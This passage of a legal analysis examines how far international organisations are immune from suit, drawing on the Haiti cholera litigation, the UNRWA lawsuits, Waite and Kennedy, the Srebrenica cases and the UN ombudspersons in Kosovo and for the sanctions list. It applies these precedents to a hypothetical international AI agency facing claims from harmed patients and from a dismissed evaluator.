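The victims filed their petition one day short of six months after the panel delivered its report to the Haitian government. The timing was probably deliberate, since they could argue that they discovered the cause of their illness only when they read the report.

These limits weaken one argument for refusing the claims, that paying them would have bankrupted the UN. At the rates in the petition, compensating everyone the UN had counted by May 2016 would have cost about $40 billion, when the yearly peacekeeping budget was about $8 billion. Under the Assembly's cap, the families of the dead could have received a total of at most $457 million. The survivors, most of whom had been ill for only days and earned very little, could have recovered only their medical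 costs and lost earnings. The total would still have been large, but member states could have paid it over several years.

The UN had paid for serious harm by peacekeepers before. After its operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, it agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million to settle claims by Belgians whom its troops had injured or whose property they had damaged. Belgium's government was willing to negotiate for its citizens, while the Haitians had to approach the UN through a small group of lawyers.

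### Georges v. United Nations

Five Haitian and American plaintiffs sued the UN in a federal court in New York in 2013, seeking to represent everyone the epidemic had harmed. The UN did not appear, but the American government argued that the UN was immune. The trial judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal on 18 August 2016. Judge Cabranes explained the appeals court's reasons in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

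The plaintiffs mainly argued that the UN earns its immunity by complying with Section 29. Lawyers call such a requirement a condition precedent, meaning something that must happen before another obligation takes effect. If the UN offered no way to settle the claims, the argument went, it had no immunity from them. Cabranes rejected this in three steps:

1. Under Section 2 of the Convention, the UN loses its immunity only in a case where it has "expressly waived" it. Since the drafters named one exception, the court inferred that they meant to allow no others.
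2. Courts do not readily treat a promise as a condition unless the text says so plainly, with words such as "if" or "provided that". No such words connect Section 2 with Section 29.
3. American courts give great weight to the government's reading of a treaty, and the government read this one in the same way.

The plaintiffs made a good point by citing the UN's own lawyers, who had told the International Court of Justice in the Cumaraswamy case that UN immunity would not leave a claimant without a remedy, because Section 29 guaranteed another means of settlement. Cabranes thought this showed at most that the UN regarded Section 29 as binding, which would not make compliance a condition of its immunity. He also set aside French and Italian rulings that had linked immunity to the availability of another remedy, because they concerned other treaties.

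The plaintiffs also argued that the UN had broken the Convention so seriously that it could no longer claim its benefits. The court did not decide whether there had been a breach, because ordinarily only a state may raise that objection, and none had done so. Finally, the court rejected a claim that immunity violated the American plaintiffs' constitutional right to go to court, because judges, prosecutors and legislators also have immunities, and some immunities are older than the Constitution.

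The judgment is hard to fault as a reading of the text, but it leaves the people Section 29 is supposed to protect with no way to enforce it. They can't sue because the UN is immune, and they can't object to the breach because they are not states. Freedman and Lemay-Hébert, in *Jistis ak Reparasyon pou Tout Viktim Kolera MINUSTAH*, regard the Section 29 duty as a counterweight to immunity, but after *Georges*, American courts will uphold the immunity whether or not the UN performs the duty.

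In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, brought in Brooklyn, another group of plaintiffs argued that the UN's repeated acceptance of liability for damage by peacekeepers that did not result from operational necessity amounted to an express waiver of its immunity. But the UN can accept that it owes compensation without agreeing to let a court award it. The court dismissed the case in 2017, and the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2018.

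### The apology and the money

The UN publicly changed its position because of a leak. The New York Times published a draft of Alston's report in August 2016, and the Secretary-General acknowledged "moral responsibility" only after that, according to CGLJ's *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016). News of the admission appeared on the day the Second Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs.

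On 1 December 2016, Ban apologized to the Haitian people before the General Assembly. He said that the UN had not done enough about the outbreak and its spread, and that it was deeply sorry for its role. He did not accept legal responsibility. Alston had welcomed the change of approach in August, but he also wanted the UN to recognize the claims as private-law matters, and argued that it could do so without giving up immunity from suit.

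Ban proposed to raise $400 million over two years. About half would pay for treating cholera and improving water and sanitation, and the other half for material help to the people and communities that had suffered most. The money was to come mainly from voluntary contributions to a trust fund, so no government had to pay anything. In 2020 a group of the UN's own human rights experts complained that the fund had raised about 5 per cent of the target and spent only a fraction of that. The UN had considered paying the families of the dead, but it put the money it had into community projects.

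*Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy*, a submission the Harvard Human Rights Clinic wrote three years after the plan began, calls the plan "fundamentally inadequate". The clinic supported the victims, but the fundraising figures alone justify much of the criticism. Even a modest award from a claims commission would have been a debt the UN had to include in its budget.

### The UNRWA lawsuits

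A more politically charged case tested the rule in *Georges* after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. In New York, victims and relatives sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and several of its officials. They alleged that the agency had knowingly let Hamas use its buildings for tunnels, weapons and command centres.

This time the American government changed its position. The Biden administration told the court in July 2024 that UNRWA was immune, but in April 2025 the Trump administration argued that it was a specialized agency, merely affiliated with the UN, and so had no immunity under the General Convention. Judge Analisa Torres rejected the Trump administration's argument and dismissed the case on 30 September 2025, noting that the General Assembly had designated UNRWA a subsidiary organ. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency*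 (2025), she also cited the UN's lawyers, who had explained that bodies like UNRWA are not fully independent because their parent organs can restructure or close them.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* reports that Torres gave little weight to either government's statement because she found the Convention's text clear. She also refused to create an exception for violations of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture. The blog criticized her for making the plaintiffs disprove immunity, but it thought the result was correct and did not expect the appeals court to have much difficulty affirming it.

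The plaintiffs appealed, and three former U.S. attorneys general supported them in a brief. Their law firm, Holtzman Vogel, says the brief is based on the Convention's language, its ratification history and UNRWA's alleged ties to terrorism. A filing by the U.S. government (2026) listed the appeal as pending in April 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

Two other suits were awaiting decisions when last reported. One began in Washington in July 2025. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc* lists arguments on dismissal through April 2026. The center represents UNRWA's American fundraising charity, which is also a defendant. The other suit is in Delaware, where a court dismissed the claims against that charity in August 2025. In December, UNRWA asked the court to dismiss the claims against the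 agency as well (UNRWA, 2025).

Under the New York ruling, the commercial exception from *Jam* would not help anyone suing an AI office inside the UN. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) explains that the 1945 American statute is irrelevant where the General Convention applies. A hostile US administration could cut the office's funding but probably could not remove its immunity just by telling a judge that the office had none.

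Courts elsewhere may be less deferential. In October 2026 a Jerusalem judge rejected UNRWA's claim that its money was immune and ordered a bank to transfer about $3 million from the agency's account to the city for unpaid property taxes, according to The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA ACCOUNT TARGETED*.

### The patients and the faulty medical model

The patients' claim resembles the Haitians', since the agency, like the UN, was trying to help the people it harmed. If the agency has a duty like the one in Section 29, its obligation to consider the claim depends on whether releasing the model was negligence or a policy decision, and "releasing the model" could describe several different mistakes.

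| What the agency did | Closest parallel in Haiti | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Released a model with a known error rate because many of the clinics had no doctor | Sending peacekeepers after weighing the risks | Policy |
| Omitted a safety test whose value experts disputed | Not screening soldiers for cholera | Arguable |
| Uploaded the wrong version of the model | Dumping waste because the pit was full | Negligence |
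| Ignored clinics' reports of dangerous doses | Leaving bad sanitation in place | Negligence, unless the agency had weighed the risk and chosen to wait |

The agency would describe all four as part of its policy of bringing medical AI to poor countries, while the patients would describe the particular mistake. The two sides in *Jam* also disagreed about what the lawsuit was really about, but a judge chose between their descriptions. Under Section 29 as the UN applied it in Haiti, the agency itself would decide which description to accept.

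National courts have long had to distinguish policy judgments from carelessness when people sue governments. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that federal regulators had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. American law protects officials' policy judgments from such suits, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that this protection does not apply where a rule leaves officials no choice. If the AI agency's own rules required a trial of children's doses before release, and its staff skipped the trial, the patients could make the same argument. The ruling would not bind an international agency, though an arbitrator might find it persuasive. If the agency had no release rules, it could defend almost any omission as a policy judgment.

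The agency could also adapt the panel's "confluence of circumstances" argument and say that the model hurt people only because the clinics were short of staff and nobody checked its advice. That might reduce what the agency owed, or make others share the cost, but it would not turn the claim into one about policy. The agency could hardly say that it didn't foresee the lack of checking, since it sent the model to those clinics because they were short of doctors.

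The size of the harm could also count against the patients. A Haitian injured by a UN truck could take the claim to a review board, but the families of more than 9,000 people killed by cholera could not get a meeting. An agency might quietly compensate one patient for a wrong dose. If the same engineering mistake injured 50,000 people, the agency's lawyers would have a much stronger reason to call the release a policy decision.

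## Waite and Kennedy, Srebrenica and the demand for another remedy

In *Georges*, the American courts refused to make the UN's immunity depend on whether the Haitians had another remedy, but some European courts do make immunity depend on this. They apply the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries whose Article 6 gives everyone the right to bring a civil claim before a court. A German judge who dismisses a suit against an immune organization may therefore put Germany in breach of the Convention. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg set out how to deal with this conflict in a case brought by two computer programmers.

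### The programmers at the European Space Agency

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy began working at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. The agency never employed them directly. A British company supplied them at first, then an Irish one. From 1982 they also contracted through companies of their own, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). In October 1990 the Irish company told them that their contracts would end at the end of the year.

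The two men sued the agency in the Darmstadt Labour Court. Under a German statute, workers hired out by a firm without an official permit become employees of the business where they work. The agency claimed immunity under its founding treaty, and the men lost in three labour courts. They also asked the agency's Council, where the member states sit, to waive its immunity. Unlike the 1947 Convention, the treaty requires the Council to waive immunity when it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency. But the Council judges whether these conditions are met, and in December 1992 it refused.

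The men then brought a case against Germany, because the space agency is not a party to the Convention. The Strasbourg judges reasoned in three steps:

1. States may limit the right to go to court, but a limit must leave the essence of the right intact.
2. The limit must have a legitimate aim. Immunity has one, because it protects organizations from interference by individual governments.
3. The limit must be proportionate to that aim. Here "a material factor" is whether the claimants had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

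The Court found two such means. The agency's Appeals Board could cancel decisions about staff and order compensation, and it could decide for itself whether the two men counted as staff. The men could also have claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The judges unanimously found no violation, although the commission that then screened cases for the Court had split seventeen to fifteen.

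Neither alternative was certain to work. Germany's highest labour court had already found that the agency did not employ the men, and the Appeals Board might well have agreed. The Strasbourg judges accepted the Board's independence because the agency's own staff regulations describe it as independent, without asking who appointed its members or for how long. They did not have to decide what would happen if a claimant had no alternative.

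### From a factor to a condition

Most national courts still uphold immunity without asking whether the claimant has another remedy. Pasquet (2021), in *Litigating the Immunities of International Organizations in Europe*, calls this the "no-conflict" approach because judges treat immunity as a limit already built into the right to a court. Under the "alternative-remedy" approach, judges accept that immunity and the right to a court can conflict, and they check whether the claimant has another remedy. Pasquet prefers this approach because it makes judges consider how their ruling will affect the claimant.

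The idea is older than the 1999 judgment. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) traces it to Germany's Constitutional Court, which said in 1974 that it would review European Community acts for as long as the Community lacked adequate protection of fundamental rights. In 1981 the same court accepted the immunity of Eurocontrol, the air traffic organization, in a staff dispute because an international tribunal could hear the case. In January 1999, a few weeks before the Strasbourg judgment, Switzerland's highest court held that the Arab League was immune only as long as it had a procedure for settling disputes with private parties.

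After 1999 more courts took this line. In 2005 France's highest court let an employee sue the African Development Bank, holding that French courts could hear a case if the claimant would otherwise have no access to a judge and the case had some link with France. According to Reinisch, national courts now often treat the existence of another remedy as relevant to immunity, and sometimes as a requirement for it.

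Belgian courts went furthest, in *Siedler v. Western European Union*. Siedler sued the Western European Union, a defence organization based in Brussels, over the end of her employment there. The organization had an appeals commission for staff, but the Belgian labour court found it inadequate. For example, the organization's governing council appointed the commission's members for short terms, and the commission did not have to hold public hearings. In December 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld the ruling, so the organization lost its immunity in the case.

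Schmitt (2016), in *Western European Union v Siedler, Belgian Court of Cassation, 21 December 2009*, calls this a far-reaching reading of *Waite and Kennedy*, because the Belgian judges tested the quality of the internal remedy as well as its existence. Riedl (2020), in *Western European Union v Siedler*, reports that the decision caused an uproar among international lawyers. If an organization has offices in ten countries, its staff tribunal could satisfy nine supreme courts and fail in the tenth, and immunity exists to prevent this kind of interference. But the organization can avoid the problem by giving its judges longer terms and opening its hearings, and neither change would hamper its work.

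In *The third-party liability of international organisations*, Henquet (2022) finds that lower courts in the Netherlands have often put access to a court above immunity, while the Dutch Supreme Court has consistently upheld immunity. In 2015, an appeals court allowed trade unions to sue the European Patent Office, which has a branch near The Hague. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling two years later, partly because individual employees could go to an international tribunal. Henquet thinks that national judges are badly placed to try such claims, but that the risk of losing immunity gives organizations a reason to set up proper remedies.

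### The Mothers of Srebrenica and the UN

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A Dutch battalion under UN command, known as Dutchbat, had been guarding the area. In 2007 ten individuals and a foundation called Mothers of Srebrenica sued the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague.

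The Dutch courts upheld the UN's immunity, but for different reasons. The appeals court applied the *Waite and Kennedy* test and thought it enough that the claimants could sue the killers and the Dutch state. It called the UN's failure to provide a remedy of its own "regrettable". In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the test did not apply, at least where the UN was acting to keep the peace under Chapter VII of its Charter, which lets the Security Council authorize force. It also relied on Article 103 of the Charter, under which members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other treaties.

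The claimants then took the Netherlands to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected all three of their arguments in June 2013.

The Srebrenica applicants argued first that the UN's immunity was only functional, so a court had to ask whether the UN needed it in this case. The judges replied that peace operations under Chapter VII were fundamental to the UN's mission, and that letting national courts try claims about them without the UN's consent would allow individual states to interfere with it.

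The claimants also argued that no immunity could cover a failure to prevent genocide. The Court rejected this argument, holding that immunity from a claim for damages applies however grave the allegation. It followed a 2012 judgment of the International Court of Justice that Germany kept its immunity from civil claims over Nazi war crimes.

Their third argument was that they had no other way to pursue the UN, and the Court agreed that this was "beyond doubt". A 1993 agreement between the UN and Bosnia provided for a claims commission, which a senior Dutch law officer had cited as an available remedy, but apparently nobody had ever set it up. The Court still found no violation. It held that the lack of a remedy did not automatically make immunity unlawful, and that the UN's failure to provide one was not the fault of the Netherlands.

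The Court added that the claim against the Dutch state might still succeed, which was a real consolation to anyone who mainly wanted compensation. But the claimants had also asked for a ruling that the UN itself had failed in its duty, and no judgment against the Netherlands could provide one.

### What the Netherlands was liable for

Two families had already won against the Dutch state. Dutchbat had made its electrician and its interpreter's father and brother leave its base, and all three men died. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable, accepting that the same conduct could be legally attributed to both the UN and the state that had supplied the troops.

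The foundation's case covered far more people and was not finally decided until July 2019. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) divided the events at 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995, after the town had fallen. Until then Dutchbat had acted within the UN's chain of command, so the state was not responsible for Dutchbat's decisions to give up observation posts or hold its fire. At that hour the Dutch government and the UN jointly decided to evacuate the refugees, and the state then had effective control over how Dutchbat carried out the evacuation.

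Even then, most of what Dutchbat did was lawful. Dutchbat kept guiding the thousands of refugees outside the base to the buses after it knew that the Bosnian Serbs were separating the men and might kill them. An appeals court held that this was wrongful, but the Supreme Court disagreed, because the Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men anyway and the Dutch soldiers were keeping women and children from being trampled.

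About 350 men were inside the base, unseen by the Bosnian Serbs. On the afternoon of 13 July, Dutchbat let them walk out with everyone else, without warning them or offering them the choice of staying. The Supreme Court found this wrongful. It estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs if they had stayed, so it limited the state's liability to 10 per cent of the losses of the men's surviving relatives.

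The 10 per cent figure measured the chance of survival that Dutchbat had taken from one group of men, not the state's share of the blame. DW's *Netherlands partially responsible for Srebrenica massacre* (2019) described the government as "only 10% liable for the atrocity", but the state was not liable for a tenth of the massacre, and under this ruling it owed nothing to the families of the thousands of other victims.

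In 2017 the appeals court had put that chance at 30 per cent, according to Rechtspraak's *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017). It did so mainly because the Bosnian Serbs had left the UN troops in the base alone. The Supreme Court thought this was poor evidence of what the Serbs would have done if they had found hundreds of men hidden there. The Serbs could have cut off food and water, they heavily outgunned the Dutch, and air support had hardly ever come. But they might have hesitated to attack UN soldiers openly, or foreign governments might have put pressure on them in time. The judges weighed these points without a formula and settled on 10 per cent, though another court could reasonably have chosen 5 or 20.

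The court did not order any payment to the claimants. Under Dutch law the foundation could not claim damages, and none of the individual claimants had lost a relative among the 350 men. The men's families would need to make their own claims. The Dutch government accepted the verdict the same day. According to Dawn's *Dutch state accepts partial liability for Srebrenica deaths* (2019), the state had paid tens of thousands of euros to several survivors in an earlier case.

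### When a member state can be sued

A state is not liable for an international organization's actions merely because it is a member, as the International Tin Council's creditors learned. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar view. In *Boivin v. France and 33 other States* (2008), it rejected a complaint against 34 governments over a staff dispute at Eurocontrol because none of them had taken part in the decision.

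Claimants do better when they can point to something the state did itself. When a state lends people to an organization, the test for holding the state responsible is whether it had effective control over the particular act. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands took this test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed and supported. The United States was not responsible for everything the contras did, because a claimant would have to show that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. The Dutch judges likewise held that a government's general instructions to its troops did not amount to control over everything the troops did later.

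An AI agency would probably borrow engineers from its members. If a Dutch engineer on loan releases the medical model on the orders of the agency's own manager, the release is the agency's act, even if the Netherlands pays the engineer's salary. If a Dutch ministry instead insists that the engineer release the model before the tests are finished, the patients may have a case against the Netherlands. They would probably have to bring it in a Dutch court, because states are usually immune in each other's courts for acts of government.

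The patients would also have to prove the telephone call. The Srebrenica claimants could draw on a parliamentary inquiry and a long report by a Dutch research institute, which set out who decided what and when. The patients are unlikely to have such a record, and the agency's copy would be inviolable.

A state also acts for itself when it enforces an organization's decisions at home. The Strasbourg court presumes that a state has respected the Convention if the state was only carrying out its legal duties as a member and the organization protects rights about as well as the Convention does. If a European government blocked the listed developer's chip orders, the developer could challenge that government's decision. The European Union's highest court heard a challenge of this kind to UN sanctions in *Kadi*.

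In *Accountability of international organisations for human rights violations*, the politician Beneyto (2013) went further and proposed that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly ask states to answer for an organization's abuses when nobody can hold the organization to account. The assembly can only recommend such a rule. The rule would have helped the people of Srebrenica, but it might also make governments less willing to join an AI agency or lend it staff.

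### Reconciling the two Strasbourg decisions

In *Waite and Kennedy*, the court seemed to accept immunity because another remedy existed, but in the Srebrenica case it accepted immunity even though there was none. Lawyers have tried several ways to reconcile the two decisions.

The Security Council's role is the most natural explanation, and the Court relied on it heavily. The Court's earlier cases about organizations' immunity had all concerned staff, whereas this dispute arose from the Council's use of its powers to keep the peace. If that is the reason, the 2013 decision matters little to an AI agency, which would almost certainly not be acting under Chapter VII when it sold a routing service or dismissed an evaluator. Article 103 of the Charter would not help the agency either, because it gives priority only to members' duties under the Charter, although Henquet finds it unclear whether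 the Court relied on that article.

The explanation has a weakness, which is the Court's own presumption that the Security Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so plainly. The Council never said that victims of the mission should go without a remedy, and the UN had agreed to a claims commission. A commission would have let the relatives bring their claims without a Dutch judge interfering in a peace operation.

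Henquet offers another explanation, based on the type of claim. Article 6 covers only disputes about civil rights, and there are good arguments that a dispute over how to defend a safe area is not a private-law matter. On that view, the Convention did not require a court hearing, and *Waite and Kennedy* still stands. But the Strasbourg judges held that Article 6 applied, because the claim rested on Dutch contract and tort law. Henquet's argument would also give organizations a reason to describe a claim as one about policy, as the UN did in Haiti. Henquet recognizes that danger and would have an independent body, rather than the UN, decide which claims are private.

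The two decisions are easiest to reconcile if "factor" has its ordinary meaning, because other considerations can outweigh even an important factor. The Court said in 2013 that its earlier judgments had never laid down an absolute rule. The Srebrenica decision is incompatible with the view that immunity always falls when there is no other remedy. *Siedler* can still stand as a stricter national rule for ordinary employment disputes, which have nothing to do with the Security Council. But Pasquet warns that lawyers for any organization can now quote the 2013 decision to play down the need for another remedy.

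Later rulings have not settled how much the absence of another remedy matters. In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), the European Patent Office had turned down a disabled applicant after a medical examination, and its staff tribunal could not hear claims from outside candidates. The office offered arbitration. The Strasbourg court held that this was a reasonable alternative, so it did not need to decide the question.

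Outside Europe, the results are mixed. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, endorsed a right of access to justice against international organizations in *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, according to Reinisch. In 2023, however, Uruguay's Supreme Court upheld the immunity of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the case of a woman who had won a judgment against it but could not collect. The court accepted that immunity restricted her constitutional rights but found it the least restrictive way to protect the organization's independence. The International Law Commission restated the demand for another remedy in its 2026 guidelines, which do not bind courts.

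### Staff tribunals and ombuds offices

International organizations have done more to provide another remedy for their employees than for any other group. The League of Nations set up a tribunal for its staff in 1927. That tribunal's successor, the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now hears cases from dozens of organizations that have accepted its authority. A new AI agency could ask to join them instead of appointing its own judges. The World Bank has had a separate tribunal since 1980. The UN replaced its old system in 2009 with a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal.

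At the UN, an employee who objects to a decision normally has 60 days to ask managers to review it. If the review doesn't resolve the dispute, the employee has 90 days to apply to the Dispute Tribunal. The judges can cancel the decision, but in a dismissal case they must also name a sum that the UN may pay instead of taking the person back. Compensation rarely exceeds two years' pay. Either side can appeal.

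Many disputes never reach a judge because an ombuds office has dealt with them informally. Staff can speak to the office in confidence. It may talk to managers, suggest a solution or arrange mediation, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. If mediation at the UN produces a signed agreement, the employee can ask the Dispute Tribunal to enforce it.

| Office | Powers | Open to | Usually excluded |
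|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dispute Tribunal and Appeals Tribunal | Cancel decisions, order compensation | Current and former staff | Consultants, individual contractors, interns, outside job applicants |
| World Bank Administrative Tribunal | Cancel decisions, order compensation | Current and former staff, including consultants whom the Bank appoints as staff | Employees of outside firms |
| UN Ombudsman and Mediation Services | Advise and mediate | Staff, with some access for contractors on a trial basis | Members of the public |
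| World Bank ombuds and mediation offices | Advise and mediate | People who work for the Bank | Members of the public, including people whom its projects affect |

Beneyto noted complaints about how the UN and the World Bank handle staff disputes. Still, a UN clerk who loses a job can take the case to a judge who can award money, which no Haitian cholera victim was ever able to do.

### The evaluator as employee and as contractor

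Suppose first that the evaluator is on the agency's staff, finds that a model can help people make a dangerous pathogen, refuses to soften the report and loses the job. If the agency has joined the ILO tribunal, the evaluator has a good forum. The judges could examine whether the agency followed its own rules, whether it gave honest reasons and whether it retaliated. They would probably not decide whether the model was dangerous, and an order to pay compensation would not make the agency publish the test result, which may be what the evaluator most wants.

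If the agency had such a tribunal, a court in Germany or the Netherlands would almost certainly uphold its immunity. If the agency instead relied on a panel of three officials picked each year by its director, the evaluator could cite *Siedler* in Brussels with some hope of success. That argument would carry little weight in Shanghai, because China is not a party to the European Convention and has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that the Human Rights Committee applies.

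A contractor is in a weaker position, and AI laboratories already outsource much of their testing. If the evaluator contracts directly with the agency, the contract will probably send disputes to arbitration. *Klausecker* suggests that this would be enough to preserve immunity in Europe. But Henquet points out that arbitration under the rules the UN uses can be burdensome for private claimants. A contractor claiming three months' unpaid fees may spend more than that on the arbitrator.

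If a staffing firm supplies the evaluator, the case resembles *Waite and Kennedy*. The evaluator could sue the firm, which has no immunity, but the firm may truthfully say that it ended the contract because the agency told it to. No court can order the agency to release the emails that would show its reasons. The evaluator could also ask the agency's tribunal to treat the arrangement as disguised employment, and should do so before the filing deadline passes. Waite and Kennedy never applied to the Appeals Board, and the Strasbourg court held that they should have.

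The evaluator would have the strongest case for being heard by a national court if they had a written refusal from the tribunal and no arbitration clause or solvent firm to turn to. A contractor could avoid much of this difficulty by asking, before signing, for a clause that gives access to the staff tribunal or for arbitration at the agency's expense.

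## United Nations ombudspersons in Kosovo and for the sanctions list

Staff tribunals and ombuds offices serve people who work for an organization, and the World Bank Group's complaint offices serve people affected by its projects. The United Nations has also exercised powers over individuals that normally belong to governments. It governed Kosovo from 1999, and its Security Council lists people whose money every country must freeze. Someone harmed by a decree or a sanctions listing has no contract with the UN and usually no private-law claim, so Section 29 of the General Convention is of little use to them.

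The UN set up ombudsperson offices in Kosovo and for the sanctions list that could investigate and make recommendations but could not give orders. The UN mission in Kosovo largely ignored the recommendations it received, while the Security Council's sanctions committee has nearly always followed its Ombudsperson's advice. The reasons for this difference matter most to a small AI company that an agency puts on a restricted list by mistake.

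### The Ombudsperson in Kosovo

In June 1999, after NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the Security Council placed Kosovo under a UN mission known as UNMIK. The head of UNMIK could make laws, appoint judges and order people detained. In August 2000, UNMIK made a law giving itself and its staff immunity from Kosovo's courts.

Seven weeks earlier, UNMIK had created an Ombudsperson to examine complaints of human rights violations and abuse of authority, including complaints against UNMIK itself. According to Beneyto, Kosovo was the first place where organizations running a territory set up human rights complaint mechanisms. The Ombudsperson could investigate and mediate but only recommend remedies. By 2006 the office had reportedly received 2,086 complaints and resolved 604.

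The first Ombudsperson, the Polish lawyer Marek Antoni Nowicki, criticized UNMIK's immunity in a special report in April 2001. He argued that organizations have immunity to protect them from interference by the local government, but in Kosovo UNMIK was the local government. He added that no democratic state gives itself complete immunity in its own courts. UNMIK kept the regulation granting this immunity despite his report.

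In February 2006 UNMIK turned the Ombudsperson into a local institution and removed its authority over UNMIK, except where UNMIK agreed otherwise. The change had some justification, because Kosovo was preparing to govern itself and the UN could hardly be expected to answer to a local official, but UNMIK still had wide powers. UNMIK created the Human Rights Advisory Panel as a replacement the following month, but the panel did not start work until November 2007. For about twenty months, nobody could investigate a complaint against UNMIK without its consent.

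### The Human Rights Advisory Panel

UNMIK appointed the Panel's three members, all foreign lawyers, from names proposed by the president of the European Court of Human Rights. Nowicki became the presiding member. The Panel applied the main human rights treaties and found against UNMIK in serious cases. In *Jočić* (2013), for example, it held that UNMIK had failed to properly investigate the disappearance and death of a Kosovo Serb civilian. UNMIK did not have to act on the Panel's findings. Beneyto reported that by November 2013 UNMIK had paid none of the compensation the Panel had recommended.

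For the most part, the Panel could consider only events after 23 April 2005, by which time the worst violence was over, and many people in Kosovo did not know it existed. People in Kosovo had no court to turn to instead. In *Behrami* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which a group of children had found unexploded NATO bombs, one of which killed a boy and seriously injured another. The Court attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN and said that it had no jurisdiction over the UN.

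UNMIK could also rewrite the Panel's rules, and did so in October 2009, when the Panel was preparing a public hearing on the deaths of two protesters shot by UN police. The new rules set a deadline of March 2010 for all further complaints. They also required the Panel to reject any complaint that the UN's own claims procedure might cover, which delayed the Panel's best-known case for two years.

### Lead in the Mitrovica camps

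In the summer of 1999, ethnic Albanians drove several thousand people out of the Roma quarter of Mitrovica, a town in northern Kosovo, and burned the quarter down. The UN moved about 600 of those people to camps on land contaminated with lead by decades of smelting at the Trepča mines. The camps were supposed to last a few months at most, but some families lived in them for more than ten years.

UNMIK learned of the danger early. In August 2000 it shut the nearby smelter because of the pollution, and a study that November found high levels of lead in the blood of local people, including Roma in the camps. Lead damages a child's brain and nervous system, usually permanently. In 2004 the World Health Organization tested children in the camps and urged UNMIK to move them. In 2006 UNMIK moved many of the families to a former French military base next to one of the old camps.

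In 2008, 138 of the residents complained to the Panel. It accepted most of the complaint in 2009 but had to drop the case under UNMIK's new rules, so the residents tried the UN's claims procedure. In 2011 the UN's lawyers refused the claims on the ground that they did not have a private-law character and amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. The UN gave the Haitian cholera victims much the same answer two years later. The Panel then reopened the residents' case and published its opinion in *N.M. and Others v. UNMIK* in February 2016, almost eight years after the complaint.

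The Panel found that UNMIK had violated the residents' rights to life, health, and private and family life, as well as the bans on inhuman or degrading treatment and on discrimination. The Panel could rule on the case despite its time limit because the families were still living in the camps after April 2005. It recommended that UNMIK publicly acknowledge its failure, apologize, and take steps to pay compensation for financial loss and suffering.

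UNMIK had not caused the pollution, and it had few safe places to put Roma families in a town divided between Serbs and Albanians. Those facts might excuse leaving the families in the camps for a few months, but they are a poor excuse for the years after 2004, when UNMIK had the test results and still governed the territory.

In May 2017 the UN expressed profound regret for the residents' suffering but did not accept liability. It announced a voluntary trust fund for projects to help Roma and related communities in Kosovo but ruled out payments to the complainants. Governments gave the fund almost nothing. Five months earlier, the UN had responded in the same way to the Haitians, who had no Panel opinion in their favor. The opinion gave the Mitrovica families an authoritative account of what UNMIK knew and when, but it apparently did not get them any money.

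### Sanctions without a hearing

The sanctions list began in 1999 with measures against the Taliban. The Security Council soon extended it to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida, and in 2015 to Islamic State. A government proposes a name to a committee of all fifteen Council members, which adds it if no member objects. Every UN member must then freeze the person's assets, bar them from travelling and stop anyone from supplying them with arms.

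The sanctions committee lists people without first hearing them, and Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, acknowledges that they do not receive due process at that stage. Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council’s Ombudsperson* (2022) reported the appointment of Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, as Ombudsperson.

At first, people could get off the list only if a government took up their case and all fifteen committee members agreed. From 2006 they could write to an official in the UN Secretariat, known as the focal point, who passed their requests on to governments.

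The experience of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, shows how harsh a listing could be. He lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. Because Switzerland enforced the travel ban, he could not leave the enclave for about six years, even though Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life. The judgment was against Switzerland alone, for how it had applied the sanctions.

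### The Kadi judgment

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the sanctions list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets by copying his name into an EU regulation, which he challenged in the EU's courts. He lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a law that merely carried out the Security Council's decision.

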